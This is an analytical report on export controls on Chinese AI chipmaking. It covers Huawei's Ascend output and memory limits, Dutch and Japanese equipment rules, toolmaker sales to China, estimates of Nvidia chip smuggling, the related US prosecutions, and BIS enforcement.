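Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Over the same period, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said, his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell to zero. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. This hurts Nvidia because its position depends on developers writing for its chips first. Chinese labs still choose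 Nvidia when they can, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei's software remains years behind.

The growth in output is limited evidence of progress at Chinese factories, because Huawei used dies made by TSMC for much of its 2024 and 2025 production. A gap in the controls had let it stockpile more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies, which were obtained in violation of the rules. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026.

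Huawei also has more orders than it can fill, so shutting out Nvidia currently raises Huawei's prices more than its output. The price of the Ascend 950PR, its main chip of 2026, reportedly rose about 20 percent after DeepSeek released V4. A memory shortage has pushed the price of the more capable 950DT above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to a Reuters report carried by Inc. Russia.

That price makes the chip poor value. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, and calculated that the B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000, the B300's advantage is more than sixfold. Chinese buyers pay Huawei's price because they are shut out of Nvidia's market, and Huawei can spend the money on developing better chips.

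Huawei's Ascend chips are improving. Huawei said in September that the Ascend 960 was three quarters ahead of schedule and due in early 2027 (City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026)). But the Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it estimates for Nvidia.

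### Memory

Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else does. Epoch AI's median estimate divides the 1.5 million chips of 2026 by where their memory comes from:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
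| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Huawei designed the 950PR around the HBM shortage. It suits the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computing but can use slower memory. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer.

Even the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November 2026, no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume, and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

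The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took more than a year to have its full effect, because Chinese companies had bought about 13 million HBM stacks before it applied. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Yet with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than in 2026, because the new Chinese supply would mostly replace what the stockpile had provided.

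This evidence strongly supports the case for controls, at least for 2026 to 2028. It is less clear how much the control has sped up CXMT. HBM is scarce and profitable worldwide, so the company would have had good reason to make it anyway.

### Advanced chips on older machines

SMIC makes Huawei's newest chips without EUV machines, and the difficulty comes from the wavelength of the light. The smallest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

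spacing = 2 × 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and 0.25 is the lowest physically possible value of a factor that reflects the rest of the process. An immersion DUV machine uses 193-nanometer light and has an aperture of 1.35, so in one exposure it can print lines no closer than about 71 nanometers apart. The tightest lines in a 7-nanometer chip are about 40 nanometers apart; the "7-nanometer" label no longer measures any part of the chip. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometer light and has an aperture of 0.33, which gives it a limit of about 20 nanometers, so it can print the chip's tightest lines in one exposure.

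SMIC instead divides the pattern for a layer among several exposures, with other processing steps in between. Each pass takes machine time, and each has to line up with the last to within a few nanometers. The extra steps raise the risk of misalignment and defects, as an analyst explains in Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

Industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40 percent with this approach, compared with the usual 80 percent, Hindustan Times reports. If a wafer holds 100 chips and costs $10,000 to process, each usable chip costs $125 at an 80 percent yield and $250 at 40 percent, not counting the cost of the extra exposures. Production also takes about eight months, compared with three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

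Yield also falls steeply as chips get larger, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if defects ruin 30 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone processors, the same defect rate would ruin 88 percent of 800-square-millimeter AI chips. That is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950.

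Estimates of China's advanced chip output differ widely. *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* (Tom's Hardware) cites a *Nikkei* figure of under 20,000 wafers a month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported about 30,000 for 2025, and SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 by the end of that year. Even the lowest figure would be enough for Huawei's AI chips. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters, so a 40 percent yield gives 56 good dies, enough for 28 two-die chips. At that rate, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 3,200 wafers a month. Low yields make Huawei's chips more expensive, but they do not explain why it makes so few in 2026.

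SMIC also needs its advanced lines for phone processors and for other AI chip designers. One of those designers, Cambricon, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 but depends on the same factories and scarce memory, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main limit on Chinese AI chips through 2028. His diagnosis differs from Epoch AI's, possibly because he was considering total Chinese demand rather than Huawei's production.

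Chinese chipmakers plan to increase advanced output to more than 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. A missing machine can delay that expansion even when the rest of a production line is ready. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in 2026 that some equipment the company had bought early might not go into production that year because supporting equipment had not arrived. Chinese chipmakers may also be near the limit of their existing machines. David Dai of Bernstein told Hindustan Times that the chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more."

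### Toward 2030

The controls have pushed Chinese engineers toward techniques that the United States restricts less. Huawei plans to stack layers of computing circuits, which puts more transistors in the same area without printing finer lines. Stacking relies on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon directly, and most of the machines for it are outside the export controls. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack more advanced silicon in 2028.

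The institute IAPS concludes in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that equipment controls have significantly set back China's AI chipmaking. The production figures support that conclusion through 2028, but they are also consistent with a larger Chinese industry afterward. Liang expects the capacity shortage to ease considerably in about five years. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output.

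That would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, so the United States would keep a large lead. The lead would be less reassuring to someone who worries about what China could do with a given amount of computing power, because 12 million H100-equivalents could, on paper, do about 375 three-month training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time.

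## How much gets through gaps in allied controls

SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without EUV machines, but the older lithography machines it uses are also foreign, mostly from ASML in the Netherlands. There is no public evidence that ASML sold any of them illegally. Chinese companies bought them before the Dutch government restricted their export, or bought models that it still allows ASML to sell them. American and Japanese toolmakers sold China other machines in the same way.

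### What the allies control

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when it stopped ASML's first such sale under American pressure. Chinese buyers then turned to DUV machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and could buy them freely for four more years.

The October 2022 US rules on chipmaking machines left a gap that Dutch and Japanese companies could have expanded to fill. A&O Shearman's *The Netherlands joins the US in restricting semiconductor exports to China* estimates that this might have cut China's setback from a decade to a couple of years. In January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding, but they did not publish its terms. IET's *Netherlands to block chip exports to China* reports that the first details came in March, when Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote to parliament.

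The Dutch order took effect on September 1, 2023. It requires a license to export certain machines to any country outside the EU and does not name China. The text is in the official gazette, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). A DUV lithography machine needed a license if it met two conditions:

- It could print features of 45 nanometers or less.
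- It could line up a new pattern with the one beneath it to within 1.50 nanometers, a measure called overlay.

The order's formula defines feature size as half the smallest line spacing that a machine can print in one exposure. This gives 36 nanometers for an immersion machine and about 52 for a dry DUV machine, which has no water under the lens. The feature-size condition therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, and the overlay condition separates newer immersion machines from older ones. Overlay matters to SMIC because the company prints its finest layers in several exposures.

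ASML's NXT:2000i and later models met both conditions, but the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i did not. The Dutch government expected only 24 license applications at first and about 20 a year afterward, so it clearly meant the rule to be narrow.

In October 2023 the United States began restricting shipments of the two older models on its own, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. When the Dutch added both to their control list in September 2024, a clause in the American rules transferred licensing to the Netherlands, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says the measure is "not an export ban" and that officials will judge each application on its merits.

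In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection machines to its export controls, an addition the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) calls "a very limited number of technologies and goods." In November 2025 the EU moved part of the Dutch list, including the newer immersion machines, onto its common list, so every member state now has to control them. The older immersion machines remain on the Dutch national list, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025).

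Japan's rules took effect on July 23, 2023, and cover 23 types of equipment. Eleven are for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three for cleaning wafers, three for etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection (IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*). Like the Dutch order, the Japanese rules apply to every destination, but exporters get a simpler procedure for shipments to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan (Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*).

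Taiwan pledged early on to support the American rules, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need permission to supply. Taiwan's and South Korea's own rules matter less for equipment, because BIS exempted neither in December 2024 and US law covers many of their machines directly.

### Acting without Wassenaar

The 2023 measures contradict CSIS's claim that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar lists. In a letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), the Dutch government said it would propose the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement but had little chance of success because Russia could block them, so it would create a national list in the meantime.

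Article 9 of the EU regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state require a license for unlisted goods, or ban their export, for reasons of public security or human rights. According to its title, the Dutch order covers machines the EU list leaves out. When China complained at the World Trade Organization in April 2023, the EU defended the Dutch measure on the same grounds, according to Agence Europe's *Beijing complains about Dutch export controls on semiconductors* (2023). Japan added its 23 items by amending a ministerial ordinance, according to Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang's *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). CSIS published a translation of the result, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

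CSIS also expects new controls to require slow legislative work. But neither the Netherlands nor Japan passed a new statute for its 2023 controls. The Dutch rule took effect 177 days after the government's letter to parliament, and Japan's took effect 114 days after the government published the amendment. When the Dutch extended their controls in September 2024, the change took effect the day after the minister announced it. The MATCH Act's deadlines are therefore tight but not legally impossible.

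EU law limits the reasons a government can give for export controls. A government can cite public security to keep advanced military chips out of China, but not to protect American toolmakers from losing sales. A ban on machines for ordinary car chips would be harder to justify than the 2023 controls.

### What Washington got for its exemption

The December 2024 rule exempted 33 countries from American control over foreign machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Japan and the Netherlands had issued countrywide controls similar to the American ones after US diplomacy, but that their restrictions on particular Chinese companies did not match those of the US.

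A country could qualify for BIS's exemption without restricting the same Chinese plants as the United States. Japan and the Netherlands have declined to restrict the same plants and have kept the exemption.

In the dispute over the two older ASML models, by contrast, Washington claimed control over particular machines and gave it up only when the Dutch required licenses for the same machines 11 months later. The comparison suggests that allies match US controls more closely when Washington makes an exemption depend on a specific change. Two cases are not much evidence, though, and the 2024 rule may have had another purpose. Claiming control over every Dutch and Japanese machine could have lost Washington the cooperation it already had.

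### Thirty-eight billion dollars of machines

The committee collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers, which have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, which was 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022, the year the American controls began.

The table puts the committee's figures for sales to restricted companies beside the revenue shares that TrendForce (2025) reports. The committee uses "restricted" for companies on the Entity List or either of two other US lists, one for investment and one for military ties, and for their known affiliates.

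| Toolmaker | Country | China's share of 2024 sales | 2024 sales to companies restricted at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 36% | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 44% | $1.23 billion |
| Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials | United States | 42%, 41% and 36% | $786 million together |

Between 2022 and 2024, the American companies' sales to restricted buyers fell by 56 percent, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. This is the best evidence that mismatched rules shift business from American to allied companies.

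But the mismatch between US and allied controls accounts for a fairly small part of the trade. Chinese companies that Washington had restricted bought about $5 billion of the $38 billion total, or 13 percent. The other 87 percent went to Chinese companies it had not restricted. Allied companies made $4.2 billion of the sales to restricted buyers. ASML, whose lithography machines have no American competitor, made most of them. Tokyo Electron's $1.2 billion is closer to what American companies might have lost to a direct rival.

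The committee's main proposals therefore go well beyond matching current American rules. It wants the United States and its allies to deny every buyer in China any machine that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the standard size for modern chips, unless Chinese companies already make a comparable one in quantity.

The toolmakers told the committee that they complied fully with export controls or had sufficient procedures to do so. The committee said it had not looked for violations and was not alleging any. It also quoted industry executives to counter the idea that their companies need sales to China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China could not buy machines, "the fabs would be built somewhere else." That looks more plausible now, because ASML expects orders to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion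 quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

ASML already depends less on China than it did in 2024. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 percent of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, and that China provided 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. China's share of system sales fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. It rose to 23 percent by the third quarter.

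China's share of ASML's machine sales has fallen faster than its spending, because ASML's sales elsewhere have boomed. ASML sold €21.8 billion of machines in 2024, so China's 40 percent share was about €8.7 billion. For 2026 it expects China to provide about 20 percent of machine sales (Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026)). If machines make up the same part of this year's revenue as they did in the third quarter, that would be about €6.4 billion, roughly a quarter less than in 2024.

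### Older DUV machines

The House committee wants the older immersion machines controlled across all of China. FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain," IO+ reports. China's share of ASML's unit sales of immersion machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. When the Dutch stopped sales of the newest models, Chinese orders for those fell to zero and orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

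The delay between American and Dutch rules also gave Chinese buyers more than a year to stock up on Dutch machines. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, but the Dutch order came 11 months later, and ASML told Chinese customers not to expect any more of the listed machines from the start of 2024.

IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and now run more than 300. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. These estimates probably count only immersion machines, because ASML sold 418 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone, and 59 percent of them, about 245, went to China.

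Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch license to send an NXT:1980i anywhere in China, although the committee describes the machine as barred only from certain Chinese plants. The Dutch government could therefore refuse every sale without writing a new rule. Instead it decides case by case, and a plant that makes 28-nanometer chips can still get the machine.

The same machines can also make 7-nanometer chips, so it is hard to establish whether such plants use them as promised. The committee warns that China "could be diverting" machines to advanced production lines but does not document a case.

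### Servicing

The United States requires a license for helping advanced Chinese chip plants, even for repairing a machine already there. The House committee found that no ally had comparable restrictions on tools and services for the companies the United States restricts.

The committee's evidence comes partly from license applications that ASML filed with BIS in 2023 and 2024. ASML asked to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers the committee links to Huawei, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but ASML could still send most items from the Netherlands without asking BIS, and it has a repair center in Beijing. The applications show that ASML wanted to serve the two chipmakers, but not how much work it did for them. IO+ puts the service revenue at stake in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

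Dutch rules do restrict some of this work. They cover specially designed parts, software and technical knowledge for the listed machines. They even require a license for equipment that raises a listed immersion machine's output by 1 percent, such as from 200 wafers an hour to 202. But dry machines are not on the list, and the Dutch government can approve any application. How much the rules narrow the gap therefore depends on licensing decisions that the government does not publish.

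### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

The House committee says toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, and it wants the allies to stop selling important components to Chinese toolmakers. Without such controls, a Chinese company that cannot buy a finished Dutch or Japanese machine may still be able to buy some of its components. The Dutch order covers parts designed for the listed machines, but not general-purpose lasers, pumps and valves.

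There is less evidence about parts than about the other gaps, and the committee gives no figure for the trade. One sign that it matters is that Shanghai Aishengna, China's new maker of immersion machines, still gets some critical parts from Japan. The gap seems smaller for optics. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and the committee reports that Chinese toolmakers, lacking optics of that quality, have turned to less efficient designs.

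### Sister plants

A control on a named company stops working when another company takes over its orders. BIS put PXW, a chipmaker in Huawei's network, on the Entity List in December 2022. SwaySure and PST have the same owner, a Shenzhen state investment company, but BIS did not list them until December 2024. Until then, toolmakers could sell SwaySure and PST many machines that they could not sell to PXW.

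Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies that were on a US list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024. Its sales to companies already listed when they bought fell from about $1.3 billion to $0.4 billion, while its sales to companies listed only later rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The committee says Lam "may have shifted" its sales to substitute buyers. These buyers' new plants may also have been at the stage when a factory buys most of its equipment.

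The 2025 rule on companies owned by Entity List firms would not have solved this problem, because PXW does not own SwaySure. The rule, which Washington suspended in its truce with Beijing, extends the restrictions on a listed firm to any company at least half-owned by that firm.

The United States also created part of the gap by licensing sales to companies it had listed. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149, denied 27, and had either returned or not yet decided the rest. The committee thinks the approvals very likely did not cover the most advanced machines. Still, they weaken the American complaint that allies supply SMIC.

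### What rests on allied machines

Nearly all the advanced chips made in China depend on Dutch or Japanese lithography machines, because Chinese ones meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs. These chips also depend on American etching, deposition and inspection machines.

China's current output of advanced chips needs few lithography machines. If a 7-nanometer wafer takes 40 immersion exposures, and a machine rated at 275 wafers an hour averages 60 percent of that rate, one machine can do about 119,000 exposures a month, enough for about 3,000 wafers. SMIC's advanced production of roughly 30,000 wafers a month would then take about ten of the more than 300 machines in the country. Reaching 500,000 wafers a month, the Chinese industry's goal for 2030, would take about 170.

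These figures are rough, and most of the installed machines make memory and ordinary chips. But the figures suggest that a ban on new sales would do little to reduce China's current output of AI chips. It would mainly limit how much China can expand advanced production without making fewer other chips. Cutting off repairs and parts could affect existing production much sooner.

In 2025, Huawei got more AI chips from its stockpile of TSMC dies than through gaps in equipment controls. The House committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China that year, a quarter of the 800,000 that Epoch AI counts. Most of the rest used the stockpiled dies. Without them, Huawei depends on SMIC and SMIC's ASML machines.

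## Smuggling and enforcement

Smugglers supplied a large part of China's American AI chips, while China bought most of its foreign chipmaking machines legally. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that.

In a typical case, a seller ships chips to a country where they need no US license, and a middleman sends them on to China without one, which breaks US law. Selling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, as Epoch AI points out, so dealers there advertise fairly openly. Researchers can therefore look for smuggled chips both where they leave legitimate supply chains and where Chinese dealers sell them.

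### Counting smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed in October 2023 that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

CNAS modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, front companies posing as cloud providers buy in bulk. For each route, CNAS relied mostly on press investigations to set ranges for the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells in a year, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges.

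The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who gave their stock, server sellers averaged about 1,200 chips and card sellers about 400. If every seller held the average, the total would be about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). CNAS treats this mainly as evidence that a market exists, since some listings were probably fake and the largest sales probably never appear on a public website.

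In April 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate and set it beside the earlier ones. ChinaTalk had extended the CNAS figure into 2025.

| Estimate | Year covered | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

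The ranges are wide because the models multiply uncertain numbers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers were selling smuggled chips in China, and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 7,800 chips, and the two high ones 1.8 million. The simulation rarely draws both extremes at once, but sales do vary widely between dealers. Journalists found some dealers who sold a few dozen chips a month and one who described a single order of 2,000.

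Epoch AI's other method starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators have found. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. The total would then be:

- 163,000 if investigators found 80 percent of the trade
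- 520,000 if they found 25 percent
- 1.3 million if they found 10 percent

Epoch AI's published estimate using this method has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It uses a median detection rate of 25 percent, which is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence on chips is not enough to tell whether that rate is right.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. One concerns servers from the American company Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, which denies wrongdoing. The rough agreement among the three estimates is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for counting dealers.

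The evidence from prices is conflicting. One broker arranged a sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, about twice what Epoch AI assumes the server makers charged. If buyers regularly pay double, enforcement is making smuggling expensive. But CNAS found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which would mean smugglers faced few obstacles in 2024.

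### The prosecutions

Since August 2025, federal prosecutors have brought at least six cases over AI chips bound for China.

| Main defendants | Goods | Route | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang (ALX Solutions, California) | H100s, about 1,600 by Epoch AI's count | Singapore and Malaysia | Arrested August 2025 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global (Texas) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | From the US to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
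| Mathew Ho, Brian Raymond, Tony Li and Harry Chen | Hundreds of Nvidia chips, including at least 50 H200s | Malaysia and Thailand | Charged November 2025 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun (Supermicro case) | At least $510 million of servers | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026 |
| Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English | Order for 750 servers, 600 with controlled chips | Thailand | Charged March 2026; the order fell through |
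| Greg Lui (Earthmade Computer, California) | More than $300 million of servers with A100s and H100s | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested October 2026 |

The dollar totals can overstate what reached China. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives $160 million for the Hsu case, but that includes shipments Hsu only attempted. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney said officers stopped about $100 million of goods from leaving the country. Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 chips as having arrived. Prosecutors called the case the first conviction for diverting AI technology, and they charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in connection with the network.

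The largest case concerns Supermicro, although the indictment neither names nor charges the company. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that Liaw, a co-founder, and Chang, a manager in Taiwan, worked with brokers to have a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only figure they give for servers sent to China is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's data, that would be about 16,000 chips.

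Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer," admitted to conspiring to violate export controls and to obstructing justice, among other charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang is a fugitive. It also reports that servers went to Alibaba through a company in Thailand, which Alibaba denies. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

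The Lui case became public after Epoch AI made its estimate and is not on Epoch's list of known cases. The FBI alleges that Lui sold the servers to the Chinese government (U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). One purchase order covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million (Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)). At that price, with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s. That would add only about 3 percent to the known total, but the case shows that a large scheme from 2023 and 2024 could stay out of public view until late 2026.

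Goods in the smaller cases also went through Southeast Asia. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators tracked ALX Solutions' shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that the defendants in the Ho case allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor. Before the November 2026 rule, sales to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally needed no license, so BIS had no application to review before shipment.

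### Nvidia's statements

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and he repeated the denial on November 20, 2025. The Justice Department had announced the ALX charges more than three months earlier, and it announced the Ho case that same day. An Nvidia spokesman responded to the Ho case by calling the company's controls "rigorous" and saying they covered even secondhand sales of older chips, Maruccia reports.

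On June 1, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang's claims in a letter to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren asked whether the audit committee considered diversion a material risk, whether it had reviewed Nvidia's compliance after the Supermicro indictment, and what documents supported the "no evidence" statements. The letter also cites Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's stock falls. Culper alleged that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, a figure that includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as smuggling.

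Huang changed his position at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and a supply chain too complicated to track (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026), and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules.

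Warren asked Huang whether smugglers had been sending chips to China when he denied it. Huang answered only about Megaspeed, which Nvidia had stopped supplying in June 2025, and insisted that his statements were truthful (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). His denial that there was evidence of *any* diversion was wrong by August 2025 at the latest, when the ALX complaint became public, even if Nvidia had not confirmed diversion by any of its direct customers that year.

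### What sellers must do

A company can break the export rules without shipping anything to China itself, for example by helping someone else do so. Many violations depend on what the seller knew. Under BIS guidance, sellers should investigate "red flags," unusual facts that suggest a product may go to a forbidden buyer or country. According to Warren's letter, a seller who cannot explain a red flag and ships anyway risks being treated as having known. Deliberately avoiding signs of a violation can increase the penalty.

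The Zheng case is an example of the export control system working. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a Thai company, and certified that they would not go to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the seller noticed that people copied on the emails worked for a Chinese company and nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai buyer and failed. The deal collapsed, as did a second order for 500 servers, and the chips were never exported. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026.

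The penalty rules may discourage sellers from investigating their buyers closely. CNAS points out that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that the seller knew, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company that does minimal checks may therefore face less legal risk than one that investigates thoroughly and finds evidence of smuggling. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with knowing violations if they ignored strong warning signs.

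Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. CNAS calculates that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to fines of more than $200 million. Actual prison sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026 a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

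### Inspectors and budgets

BIS also sends officers abroad to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. As of 2025 it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and only one of them covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to CNAS. In 2024 it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS officers can investigate in China, so checks in the countries that goods pass through on the way there matter more.

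Inspectors who only count servers can be fooled by replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Supermicro case showed non-working replicas to the company's auditors in August 2025, and prepared replicas for a Commerce Department inspection later that year, after the real servers had gone to China. A test that requires each machine to respond electronically would be harder to pass with a replica.

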